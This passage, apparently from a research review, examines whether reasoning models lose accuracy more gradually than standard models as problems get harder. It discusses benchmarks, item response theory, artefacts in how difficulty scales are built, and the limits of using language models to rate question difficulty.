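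Wording also affected accuracy, which fell by about 25 points at similar problem sizes when a language model rewrote the clauses as short detective, spy or heist stories with the same logic. Repeating 50 clauses with new names was about as hard as adding 50 different ones, so the models seem to have gained little from the repetition.

The main experiment does include one clearly standard model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, but no reasoning model from the same base. It shows how much depends on what counts as a correct answer. In one family, all the lists are possible, and the model must also give an assignment that makes every clause true. These are percentages:

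| Clauses | Llama: right verdict | Llama: valid assignment | GPT-OSS-120B: right verdict | GPT-OSS-120B: valid assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 55.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 98.3 | 13.3 | 100 | 83.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.7 | 100 | 53.3 |
| 200 | 98.3 | 0 | 73.3 | 23.3 |

By 100 clauses, Llama, the standard model, almost never produced a valid assignment, while GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model, still succeeded about half the time. On the verdict alone, Llama's score hardly fell and GPT-OSS-120B's fell by almost 27 points, but Llama answered "possible" for nearly every list, including 88.3% of the impossible ones.

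On the impossible lists, Llama's accuracy rose with difficulty, from 0% at 5 clauses to 20% at 100. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 91.7% to 40% over the same range, and Qwen3-Next-80B, another reasoning model, fell from 100% to 76.7%. Each of these figures comes from only ten lists, worded in six ways.

### Steep drops without a matched comparison

Several other benchmarks report steep declines for reasoning models but can't show whether standard models decline faster. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, released over 100 problem generators with adjustable difficulty. They highlight the following drops from easy to hard settings, in percentage points:

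| Category | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 71.9 | 61.8 |
| Graphs | 33.8 | 29.6 |
| Geometry | 33.1 | 11.8 |
| Algorithms | 25.6 | 27.9 |

On the hard settings, o3-mini averaged 63.5% and R1 59.5%, compared with 41.5% for Llama 4 Maverick and 40.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two best standard models that Stojanovski and colleagues discuss. The reasoning models were more accurate on hard problems, but a model can score lower on both easy and hard problems without a larger drop between them. Stojanovski and colleagues infer from the drops that current models have "shallow competencies". The size of a drop also depends on how far apart the easy and hard settings are, and that gap isn't necessarily the same for code and geometry.

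The range of difficulty matters just as much within one type of problem. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) reports one model's results on logic puzzles of four sizes. The model solved about 92% of the small puzzles, 89% of the medium, 78% of the large and 20% of the extra-large. A test that stopped at large puzzles would have shown a loss of 13 points instead of 71.

Utsho and colleagues tested models on nine families of puzzles, also without a standard model for comparison. Average success fell most between difficulty levels 3 and 4, but the levels mean different things in different puzzles. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems up to level 6, and these were of the same general kind as the ones Es-sebbani and colleagues used. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the only model to solve a Rubik's Cube at level 6. In Sudoku, most models failed even at level 1.

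Utsho and colleagues define a model's collapse threshold as the point where its accuracy falls most steeply. Even a smooth decline has such a point, so finding one doesn't show a sudden loss of ability. They also expect genuine reasoning to decline gradually and pattern matching to decline abruptly, but a small, constant chance of error per move is enough to make accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi fall abruptly.

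Testing at a single level of difficulty is not enough to compare different models. In *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026), Qwen3-14B stayed above 90% at every level of a set of logic problems, while Llama3-8B fell below 30% on the harder ones. The researchers therefore chose levels separately for each model, keeping those where it succeeded between 30% and 90% of the time. That works well for studying how models fail, but comparing how their accuracy declines requires each model's results at every level.

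### Written proofs and interactive games

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) argue that puzzles with long solutions, such as the Tower of Hanoi, are the wrong test because they mostly measure bookkeeping. In their benchmark, ProofGrid, models write, check and repair logical proofs in a simple notation. The problems and solutions are at most a few pages long, so token limits should not matter. A program finds the first real error in each proof and ignores minor slips in notation.

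On one proof-writing task, GPT-4.1, a standard model, scored 35% and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, scored 94%. On MATH-500, the older mathematics test, they scored 87.6% and 91%. The much wider gap on the proof-writing task fits the idea that reasoning models have a larger advantage on harder problems, but the two models come from different companies and the tests differ in many ways besides difficulty. Reasoning models also differ greatly from one another. On a harder proof-writing task, o3 scored 22% and the smaller o4-mini scored 6%, although o4-mini had scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME.

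Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often write proofs containing errors that they reject when given the same inference on its own. A model can therefore apply a rule correctly to a single inference but not reliably in a long argument.

The gentlest declines come from games in which the model has to gather its own information. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built 474 games, each with five levels of difficulty. In a simple one, the program hides a number and the model asks questions about it until it is ready to answer. Higher levels mainly have more possibilities to rule out. These are the success rates at the two ends of the scale:

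| Model | Level 1 (%) | Level 5 (%) | Points lost | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.31 | 67.93 | 13.4 | 0.72 |
| Claude 4.5 | 81.86 | 67.09 | 14.8 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.61 | 40.53 | 20.1 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 59.92 | 36.53 | 23.4 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-max | 58.65 | 32.28 | 26.4 | 1.09 |

No model collapses, and the two measures of decline give the same ranking for these five. The curves are so flat partly because of how Fan and colleagues chose the games. They first tried a larger set on GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, then removed games with success rates above 90% or below 10%, which took out many of the problems on which a collapse would have been visible.

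Some failures also had little to do with difficulty. Fan and colleagues counted 316 games that Gemini 3.1 Pro lost by breaking the required format and one that it lost by running out of turns. They do not state how much each model reasoned before answering, so the table compares models without isolating the effect of reasoning.

Newer models will be harder to compare in this way. At the end of 2026, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are no longer among the strongest models, and several of the strongest models always reason. A test like that of Fu and colleagues could compare low and high reasoning effort on these models, but not reasoning with no reasoning.

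## Taking difficulty from human or model results

Researchers can rate the difficulty of most test questions, which don't come from a generator with a difficulty setting, by how often people or models get them wrong, how long people take, or labels that people assign. Each of these scales can make a reasoning model appear to hold up better on harder questions than it does.

### Error rates from a national exam

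KCSAT-ML, a set of Korean exam problems, has one of the best human difficulty scales. Of its 664 mathematics problems, set between 2014 and 2025, 339 come with the percentage of students who got them wrong. EBSi, an education platform run by a Korean public broadcaster, collects these figures from a large share of the students after each exam. Park and colleagues call a problem easy if up to 50% of students got it wrong, medium if 51% to 75% did, and hard if more than 75% did.

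The error rates predict model accuracy better than the points that examiners assign. Without extended reasoning, error rates explain 27% of the variation between problems in average model accuracy (R² = 0.27), and points explain 15%. With extended reasoning, the figures are 18% and 5%. The comparison slightly disadvantages points, because all 339 problems are worth either three or four, which limits how much variation points can explain.

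The exam's format also affects the human scale. Of the 339 problems, 203 were originally multiple-choice, and Park and colleagues removed the options before giving the problems to models. A student who can't solve a five-option question still has a one in five chance of guessing right, so even an impossible question would have an error rate of only about 80%. Multiple-choice questions make up 111 of the 148 easy problems but only 9 of the 78 hard ones. Some problems may therefore count as hard partly because students had no options to guess from.

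These are the average accuracies over the models tested, in percent:

| Condition | Easy | Medium | Hard | Points lost | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low budget | 45.7 | 32.5 | 25.3 | 20.4 | 0.91 |
| Extended reasoning | 83.0 | 69.7 | 58.6 | 24.4 | 1.24 |

Park and colleagues report that the gain from reasoning peaks at moderate difficulty, but these averages barely show it. The gain is 37 points on easy and medium problems and 33 on hard ones. The 136 problems that were short-answer in the original exam show a small peak, with gains of 35.2 points on easy problems, 38.5 on medium ones and 33.2 on hard ones.

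Models with extended reasoning were much more accurate than standard models at every level, but they did not lose fewer points as difficulty rose. In 14 of 22 model families, reasoning added fewer points on hard problems than on easy ones. Park and colleagues think this is partly a floor effect, and prefer to count the problems on which a model does worse than the students. By that measure, reasoning helped more on hard problems by at least 10 percentage points in 8 families, helped more on easy problems by at least 5 points in 2, and fell in between in the other 12.

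The baseline matters here too, because some of the low-budget runs behind the table's averages probably included written working. The low-budget prompt asked for only the final answer, and most models then scored below 15% overall, but the table's averages imply about 37%. In one of the paper's examples, the "low-budget" answers average about 945 tokens. When Park and colleagues compared 25 families with reasoning fully off and on, using only the exam's original short-answer problems, scores fell by about the same amount from easy to hard problems, 21.6 points without reasoning and 18.7 with it.

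A more informative comparison tests the same model with two prompts. On the 23 problems that at least 93% of students failed, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, a standard model, solved none when it had to give a bare answer and 9 when the prompt simply asked it to solve the problem. Its reasoning counterpart, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, solved 6. Writing out the steps thus accounts for the whole gain on these problems, although 23 is too few to rule out some benefit from reasoning training. Over all 339 problems, the reasoning model led 61.7% to 54.6%.

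### How long people take

Difficulty can also be rated by how long a task takes a human, which is measured in units of time rather than labels like "easy" and "hard". emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the METR paper of that name, defines an agent's time horizon as the time a human expert would need for tasks that the agent completes at a given success rate. If accuracy is plotted against human time, the 50% time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. METR found that this horizon had been doubling about every seven months.

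The time a person takes on a task reflects both its length and the difficulty of each step. Adding up a thousand prices takes longer than solving a short riddle, but most people who fail the riddle could do the sum. The measured time also depends on who is timed. If researchers time only the people who succeed, the times for the hardest tasks come from the most able people, so those tasks look quicker than they would be for others.

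Ryan Greenblatt, in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, applied METR's method to models that had to answer easy mathematics problems immediately, without written reasoning. Testing the same models with written reasoning would give a second time horizon, and the ratio of the two would show how much reasoning lengthens the horizon. A longer horizon with reasoning would be evidence that accuracy falls at a higher difficulty, but it wouldn't show whether the decline is also more gradual.

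Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate how long the problems would take a typical AIME participant, rather than timing people. If the estimates are all too long by the same factor, both horizons are wrong but their ratio is right. If that factor is larger for harder problems, the ratio is wrong too, because the two horizons fall at different points on the scale.

### Labels that people assign

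Labels are the easiest human difficulty ratings to collect, but they record how hard someone expects a question to be. Lian, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built the A-Eval benchmark in *What is the best model?* by asking five annotators to write 678 practical questions and label each one easy, medium or hard. Five annotators then reviewed every question, including whether its level was appropriate. The researchers did not test whether people fail the hard questions more often.

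*Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with standard models on A-Eval-2.0, a revised version of A-Eval. The comparisons included DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and several models distilled from R1 with standard models that had the same or a closely related base. The percentage gain from reasoning grew with difficulty, and reasoning sometimes lowered scores on easier questions.

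Percentage gains tend to grow as the baseline falls. An improvement from 80 to 84 is a gain of 5%, while one from 40 to 44 is a gain of 10%, though both are 4 points. The largest overall gain in the study, 212%, went to a small model trained for mathematics that had done badly on general tasks. Zhao and colleagues chart the gains at each level only as percentages, so it is unclear how much of the pattern would remain in points. The losses on easier questions are firmer evidence, because a percentage loss is also a loss in points. When reasoning lowers a model's score on easy questions and raises it on hard ones, the drop in score from easy to hard questions must be smaller in points too.

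Standard models can show a similar pattern, with larger models declining at higher difficulty than smaller ones. Lian and colleagues tested eight standard models from one family, ranging from 0.5 billion to 110 billion parameters. Models with up to 4 billion parameters were most sensitive to the step from easy to medium, while those with 14 billion or more were most sensitive to the step from medium to hard.

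Before using a set of labels, researchers should check that accuracy falls steadily from one level to the next. In Pall (2026), *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, it mostly doesn't. The paper's benchmark has 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, labelled by the number of reasoning steps they require. An easy question asks for one fact from a passage, while a hard one involves several regulations or complex arithmetic. Accuracy fell at each step for only three of twelve models, which appear first in this table:

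| Model | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5 | 89.0 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 72.5 | 68.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.4 | 76.4 | 73.4 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79.4 | 85.2 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 72.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 |

Three levels can be ordered in six ways, so if the labels were meaningless, about two of the twelve models would still score lower at each harder level by chance. The twelve models' average accuracy is 80.1% on easy questions, 80.2% on medium and 80.1% on hard, so the labels are almost unrelated to how hard the questions are for these models. Pall suggests that the hard questions state their cues explicitly, while medium ones often depend on a single subtle clause.

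The last two rows show a standard model and a reasoning model that is a distilled version of it. From easy to hard, the standard model gains 11.2 points and the reasoning model gains 2.5. Someone who trusted the labels could mistake this for evidence that reasoning makes a model less robust.

The scoring makes this worse. Pall used a program that compared answers with a reference text. A second language model later checked 99 of the distilled model's answers that the program had rejected, and accepted 93 of them. Pall also attributes Gemini 2.5 Pro's decline, the steepest of the three, to the scoring rule.

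### The Rasch model

The percentage of correct answers on a question depends on who takes the test. A problem that 30% of students at an elite contest solve is probably harder than one that 30% of all students solve. Item response theory, a family of statistical models used in educational testing, accounts for this by estimating test-takers' ability and question difficulty together.

The simplest of these is the Rasch model. If test-taker j has ability θⱼ and question i has difficulty βᵢ, then

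P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θⱼ − βᵢ))).

The log-odds of a correct answer are simply θⱼ − βᵢ. When difficulty rises by one unit, everyone's log-odds fall by one unit, whatever their ability. If two models fit the Rasch model, neither declines more slowly than the other in log-odds, but they can differ greatly in points. These are the accuracies of two models with abilities of 2 and 4:

| Difficulty | Ability 2 (%) | Ability 4 (%) | Gap in points |
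|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 98 | 10 |
| 3 | 27 | 73 | 46 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 10 |

Which model loses more points depends on the range of difficulty tested, as with the two Tower of Hanoi solvers earlier. The gap between the models is also widest at moderate difficulty, so a uniform rise in ability would be enough to produce the peak in gains from reasoning that Park and colleagues report there.

To test for a difference in slope, researchers need an extra term:

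log-odds = θⱼ − βᵢ + δRⱼβᵢ,

where Rⱼ is 1 for reasoning models and 0 for standard ones. If δ is 0, both kinds decline equally. If it is 0.2, a reasoning model loses only 0.8 units of log-odds for each unit of difficulty. Fitting the plain Rasch model and comparing abilities can't answer the question, because the model assumes that δ is 0.

*Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses item response theory to rate four of its six sets of problems. For multiple-choice questions, it combines the Rasch formula with the correction for guessing described earlier. The ratings for competition mathematics come from the percentage of students who solved each problem. Those for school mathematics, science questions and common-sense questions come from the results of thousands of language models on a public leaderboard. The other two sets, programming problems and chess puzzles, are rated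 with Glicko-2, a rating system for games, by treating each attempt as a match between a person and a problem.

A weakness of the competition ratings is that Ding and colleagues knew only what percentage of students solved each problem, not which students solved it. To put contests with different entrants on one scale, they must have relied partly on assumptions about how able each group was.

They then tested six leading models of early 2024, all of them standard, and the decline varied even among these. On school mathematics, accuracy fell most gradually for Claude 3 Opus and most steeply for Qwen1.5-110B. On chess puzzles, GPT-4 Turbo did better on the simpler ones and Claude 3 Opus on the more complex ones, where its accuracy even rose. This variation is another reason to compare matched pairs.

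### Ratings from thousands of models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, took the model-based approach further to prepare for a training experiment. They fitted the Rasch model to leaderboard results for six benchmarks, with between 4,354 and 5,870 models per benchmark, and sorted each benchmark's questions by difficulty into ten equal groups. They then tested Qwen3 models, which had not been used to produce the ratings. Accuracy fell consistently from the easiest group to the hardest, so the ratings passed the check that Pall's labels failed.

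The ratings mostly correlated weakly with human measures of difficulty. The highest rank correlations were 0.56 with answer length on the competition problems in MATH and 0.49 with the number of reasoning steps on school problems. Neither measure was reliable elsewhere. The correlation was −0.08 for the number of steps on MATH and −0.28 for answer length on MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many academic subjects. School grade and experts' ratings also correlated poorly.

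Kordi and colleagues conclude that language models and people find different things difficult. However, their human measures are labels and features of the text, not people's error rates. Park and colleagues used students' error rates, which had a correlation with average model accuracy of −0.52 without extended reasoning and about −0.42 with it. These correlations are far from perfect, but they suggest that poor labels partly explain the weak correlations, not only a difference between people and models.

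Ding and colleagues checked their model-based ratings by asking people which of two problems was harder. The ratings matched people's judgments best on school mathematics, while many participants found it hard to rank the science and common-sense questions. According to Kordi and colleagues, Ding's group had selected the rating models whose difficulty rankings best matched people's. If so, some of the agreement results from that choice.

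Difficulty ratings based on model results have a limited range. If every model answers the same questions, the Rasch model gives the same difficulty to any two questions that equally many models solve. All twelve of Pall's models answered 143 of the 406 questions correctly, so those questions would tie for easiest. Questions that no model solves tie for hardest, even if a newer model would solve some of them easily. A scale built from older models therefore can't distinguish the difficulty of the problems on which the strongest current models would start to fail.

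### When selection creates the difference

A more serious error occurs when the models under test also decide which problems are hard. Suppose that a standard model and a reasoning model each have a 60% chance of solving every problem in a set. The problems are all equally difficult and the models are equally good. A researcher runs the standard model once, calls the problems it failed "hard" and the rest "easy", and reports the scores:

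| | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Reasoning model | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The reasoning model appears unaffected by difficulty only because of how the researcher sorted the problems. If the researcher had defined "hard" by the reasoning model's failures, the two rows would be swapped.

Sorting by the average of both models' results treats them equally but still produces a false decline. 36% of the problems are solved by both models, 48% by only one and 16% by neither. Each model scores 100%, 50% and 0% on these groups, although all the problems are equally hard. Averaging over many models reduces this problem because each model contributes only a small part of the rating.

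Running the standard model again would expose the error in this example, because it would score about 60% on both groups. The school problems in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* are a real case of this error, because the small model that had failed them before its training could still occasionally solve each one.

New runs are not always enough. Suppose instead that each model reliably solves 60% of the problems and reliably fails the rest, and that the two models' failures are unrelated. However often the researcher repeats the test, the standard model will score 100% on the problems it first solved and 0% on those it first failed, while the reasoning model will score 60% on both groups. The scale then measures a real property of the problems, but one that affects only the standard model's results.

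The remedy is to take the ratings from other models as well as other runs. The rating models should exclude those under test and their close relatives, since models from one family may share weaknesses. They should also include both reasoning and standard models, or the scale will again reflect what is difficult for one kind.

For similar reasons, Park and colleagues rejected a difficulty scale based on how much models disagree about each problem. Disagreement explained nearly 80% of the variation in average accuracy, far more than students' error rates did. But it is calculated from the same results it is supposed to predict, since it depends on p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that solve the problem. Students' error rates avoid this circularity because they exist before any model is tested.

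### How human and model difficulty diverge

Even a difficulty scale that is independent of the models can fit one kind of model better than another. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* provides evidence of this from GPT-OSS-20B, using the competition problems that Ding and colleagues rated from students' results. The study trained a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations before it starts to answer, to predict how difficult each problem would be for the model. The probe's predictions had a correlation of about 0.65 with difficulty for students when the model used low reasoning effort, and about 0.45 when it used high effort.

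These figures are the probe's predictions rather than observed failures, and the correlation between those predictions and the model's actual success rate fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort. Noisier predictions would correlate less with human difficulty, so the figures may overstate the divergence. The exam results of Park and colleagues also suggest a divergence, since students' error rates explain less of the variation in model accuracy when models use extended reasoning. But this could also be partly a ceiling effect, because accurate models leave less variation to explain.

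An earlier paper, *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025), followed a small Qwen model through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. During training, a probe for human difficulty became more accurate, while a probe for difficulty derived from other models' results became less accurate. The first probe used competition mathematics and the second used school mathematics, so the source of the ratings may not be the only reason for the difference.

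Reasoning models still respond to human difficulty in one way, by writing more on problems that people find harder. Park and colleagues found that extended reasoning used about 102 more tokens for each additional percentage point of student error. GPT-OSS-20B also wrote more on problems that people find hard, even when it could reliably solve them. A long chain of thought can therefore indicate that people would struggle with a problem without meaning that the model is likely to fail.

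A model's accuracy curve is flatter when the difficulty scale poorly matches how hard the problems are for that model. Suppose the scale exactly matches how hard each problem is for a standard model, so the model loses one unit of log-odds for each unit of difficulty. For a reasoning model, the problems vary just as much in difficulty, but their difficulty has a correlation of only 0.5 with the scale, so the model loses on average only half a unit of log-odds per unit on the scale. It has as many hard problems as the standard model, but they are spread more evenly between the two ends of the scale.

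A reasoning model's accuracy may decline more slowly on a difficulty scale built from human or standard-model results only because different problems are hard for it. Researchers can check this by building a second scale from the results of other reasoning models. If this explanation is right, the second scale should flatten the standard model's curve instead. If the reasoning model's accuracy still declines more slowly on the second scale, the explanation is unlikely.

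## Asking a language model to rate difficulty

Asking a language model how hard each question is takes less time than testing people or models, but the ratings match students' results only loosely. Errors in the ratings can create or hide a difference in how much two models' performance drops on harder questions.

### What goes into the prompt

A rating prompt describes a scale, presents the question and asks for a number or a label. It should also specify who would find the question hard. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) has one of the more precise prompts. It identifies the examinees as students at US medical schools and asks for a percentile, from 0 for the question the most students got right to 100 for the question the fewest got right. It also explains that examinees can see figures missing from the text, so the model shouldn't count a missing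 figure as difficulty.

Prompts also differ in whether they specify who would find the question difficult. *ProMedical* (2026), which filters medical training data, asks for "difficulty and complexity" from 1 to 10 without specifying this. *3DS* (2024) asks the model to rate from 1 to 5 how hard a medical instruction is "for you", meaning the model itself. A question about a rare drug could be very hard for a student and trivial for a model trained on the drug's label, so these prompts can produce different ratings even if every rating is accurate.

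The rater may or may not see the correct answer. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) included it so that a bad rating couldn't come from the rater's failure to solve the question. But a question may look easier to a rater that already has the answer.

Researchers can also ask a model which of two questions is harder. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) presents each pair in both orders, which shows whether a model tends to pick whichever question comes first.

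The main attraction of all these methods is that they save time and effort. Each medical question that Li and colleagues used had been given to more than 300 students. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, note that reviewing newly piloted exam questions can take several months or even a year. A model can rate thousands of questions in an afternoon. It can also rate open-ended requests, such as requests for advice, which have no answer key and therefore no error rate.

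### Agreement with students' results

Li and colleagues ran the broadest test of such ratings. They asked 21 models to rate the difficulty of 4,183 questions from a medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test and the two parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. They compared the ratings with difficulty levels based on students' results. The average rank correlation was 0.28, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.41 on SAT mathematics but only 0.13 on the medical exam. GPT-4.1, a standard model, did best at 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34.

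The models, especially the stronger ones, also agreed with one another more than with the students. Averaging many raters' scores removes errors that differ between raters, but not errors they share.

Wang and colleagues studied 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admission test, labelled easy, medium or hard. They measured agreement with these labels by weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and counts a two-level mistake four times as heavily as a one-level mistake. On 217 test questions, GPT-4.1 scored 0.578 at its best setting. ConvBERT, a much smaller language model that they trained on about 1,000 of the other questions, scored 0.625.

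GPT-5 did worse, and its agreement fell when it reasoned more:

| Rater | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, temperature 0 | 0.578 | 0.600 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 0.410 | 0.518 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 0.294 | 0.462 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 0.198 | 0.457 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.217 | 0.472 |

At medium effort, GPT-5 rated 181 of the 217 questions easy and none hard. Of the 65 hard questions, it rated 37 easy and 28 medium. GPT-5.4 rated only 3 of those 65 questions hard. But the rank correlation fell much less than kappa did. GPT-5's ratings still tracked difficulty to some extent, and its main error was in where it set the boundaries between levels. Its ratings are therefore more useful for ranking questions than its kappa suggests.

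These two studies aren't fully independent, since three researchers worked on both and many of the questions are probably the same.

*Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models* (Jain, Hollander and colleagues, 2025) is more favourable. The researchers took reading questions that 2,142 learners had answered and used item response theory to estimate each question's difficulty from the results. They then had GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 estimate the same difficulties. GPT-4o's estimates aligned moderately with those from the learners' results but covered a narrower range, and o1's range was narrower still. Jain and colleagues conclude that language models could offer a scalable way to rate question difficulty.

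The prompt, however, included aggregated data on how students had performed, so the model could base its ratings partly on the results it was supposed to predict. The comparison also mostly concerns the overall spread of the estimates, and two sets of ratings can have a similar spread while disagreeing about individual questions. The study is therefore weak evidence that a model can rate questions nobody has yet answered.

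### Agreement with experts and programming sites

When a benchmark has no student results, researchers usually compare a model's ratings with experts' labels. *QuantumBench* (Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025) did this for 769 questions about quantum science. Three researchers in the field rated the questions from level 1, where the answer is immediate, to level 5, where it isn't easy to see how to solve the problem. Each question's label was the median of their ratings. GPT-5-chat-latest, a version of GPT-5 that answers without extended reasoning, rated the same questions by the same criteria.

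The experts rated most questions level 2 or 3. GPT-5 rated them harder overall and spread its ratings almost evenly over levels 2, 3 and 4. Minami and colleagues suspect it couldn't tell the middle levels apart and chose among them at random. An even spread doesn't establish this, because a good rater could also use three levels equally often.

The experts' labels may also be wrong, because nobody measured how often people get these questions wrong. The tested models' accuracy did not differ significantly between the experts' levels 2 and 3, and models averaged only 29.2% on one question the experts placed at level 2. A better test of GPT-5's ratings would be whether they predict other models' accuracy more closely than the experts' labels do.

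*MDAgents* (2024) compared four models' ratings of the complexity of medical questions, on a three-level scale, with the majority opinion of physicians. The correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.11, which is almost no agreement. These are older models, and the prompt defined complexity by what kind of doctor could answer the question rather than by how many would get it wrong.

In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, Tabib and Deedar (2025) asked GPT-4o to label 1,825 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode as easy, medium or hard. It matched the site's label 37.75% of the time, little better than the 33% expected from random guessing. It called 321 of the 385 hard problems easy. LightGBM, a program that combines many decision trees, matched 86% of the labels.

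The comparison was unequal. LightGBM received each problem's numerical limits and its acceptance rate, the share of submitted solutions that pass, which is itself a measure of how hard people find the problem. Tabib and Deedar removed or paraphrased these numbers in GPT-4o's version. Without the exact limits, a problem can become easier, since a simple method that works for a list of ten numbers may be far too slow for a million. GPT-4o may sometimes have given a reasonable rating to this easier problem.

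Tabib and Deedar also asked GPT-4o to write 385 new hard problems and then rate them. It rated 384 of them medium. They treat this as inconsistent with its tendency to call real hard problems easy, but nobody measured how hard the new problems were, so "medium" may be correct.

### Do reasoning models rate better?

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) found that reasoning gave models no advantage in rating how hard questions were for themselves, even though it could let a rater work through a question and notice where someone might go wrong. The study divided 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, into groups of four. Each model saw the four questions in a group with their answers and ranked them from easiest to hardest for itself.

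To check a model's ranking of questions by difficulty, Ezra and colleagues had the model answer each question separately. Questions it got right counted as easier than questions it got wrong, and within each group, questions that took fewer tokens counted as easier. The ranking's score was the share of question pairs it put in the right order, so guessing would give 50%. Four reasoning models averaged 68.3% and their four standard counterparts averaged 68.7%, although the reasoning models answered more questions correctly (88.2% against 80.1%).

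The ranking test differed slightly between the two groups. When a model gets both questions in a pair right, or both wrong, only the token counts determine the correct order. If results on different questions were independent, this would happen in about 79% of pairs for the reasoning models and 68% for the standard ones. The reasoning models therefore had to predict small differences in length more often. Most of the model pairs also weren't closely matched. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was compared with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The result is good evidence against a large advantage for reasoning models, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

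The more closely matched models in Li and colleagues' study gave mixed results on whether reasoning improves difficulty ratings. Qwen3-32B's ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with students' results when it reasoned and 0.31 when it didn't. But Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.35, while a reasoning model built by distillation on the same base model scored 0.27. Together with GPT-5's poor results at higher effort, this suggests that stronger reasoning doesn't make a model a safer choice for rating difficulty.

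Models judge difficulty better when they rate their own effort after answering. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models attempt 38 kinds of task and then rate their effort, ability and confidence from 1 to 10, along with four other qualities. High effort and low ability ratings usually predicted wrong answers better than low confidence ratings did, and effort worked best on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning. These ratings could help a user decide which answers to check, but they make a poor common scale for comparing models because each rating depends on one model's attempt.

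### Where the errors come from

One likely source of error is that strong solvers misjudge what weaker ones find hard. Among the third of medical exam questions that were hardest for students, Li and colleagues found that 70.4% were each solved by more than 90% of the models doing the rating. Telling a model to act as a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

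The instruction can still improve ratings. On 1,338 of Wang and colleagues' questions, it raised GPT-5's kappa from 0.136 to 0.433. Li and colleagues found that single roles had inconsistent effects, but averaging a model's ratings over several roles raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. They attribute the gain to random errors cancelling out, since the models weren't imitating students convincingly.

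Raters may also rely on surface cues. Minami and colleagues suggest that long descriptions and many equations led GPT-5 to overrate the difficulty of elementary problems, though they did not test this. Some prompts encourage this reliance, such as the one in *ProMedical*, which tells the rater to consider the level of technical terminology and the presence of quantitative components.

Surface cues are of some use. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on countable features of the text, and it reached a kappa of 0.549, close to GPT-4.1's best. But a cue that predicts students' mistakes may have little to do with a model's mistakes, and length can affect models directly.

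Many raters also use only part of the scale. In *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment*, Ehara (2026) asked two models to place 10,004 English sentences on the six levels of a standard language-learning scale. GPT-OSS-120B put 30 sentences in the top two levels combined, while Qwen3-235B put 436 there. An accuracy curve based on GPT-OSS-120B's ratings would have almost no data at the hard end, where a collapse in accuracy would appear.

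Small changes in set-up can affect the ratings. Raising GPT-4.1's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered its kappa from 0.578 to 0.447 on the same questions. Adding three labelled examples to the prompt lowered GPT-4.1's kappa but slightly raised GPT-5's. A newer version isn't reliably better, since GPT-5.4's kappa was 0.197, about the same as GPT-5's. If a provider updates a model halfway through a rating job, the resulting change in ratings can look like a difference in difficulty between the first and second halves of the test.

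The direction of the error also varies. GPT-5 rated quantum problems as harder than experts did and reading questions as easier than student data implied, so no fixed correction would work for both.

The rater may also be related to one of the models being tested, which can bias the comparison. If the rater tends to rate questions it would fail as hard, and the reasoning model shares its weaknesses, the hard group will contain more of the reasoning model's likely failures. That model's accuracy will then seem to fall faster with difficulty than it would with an unrelated rater. A rater related to the standard model would bias the comparison the other way. This is a milder form of the selection error that occurs when researchers sort problems by one model's results.

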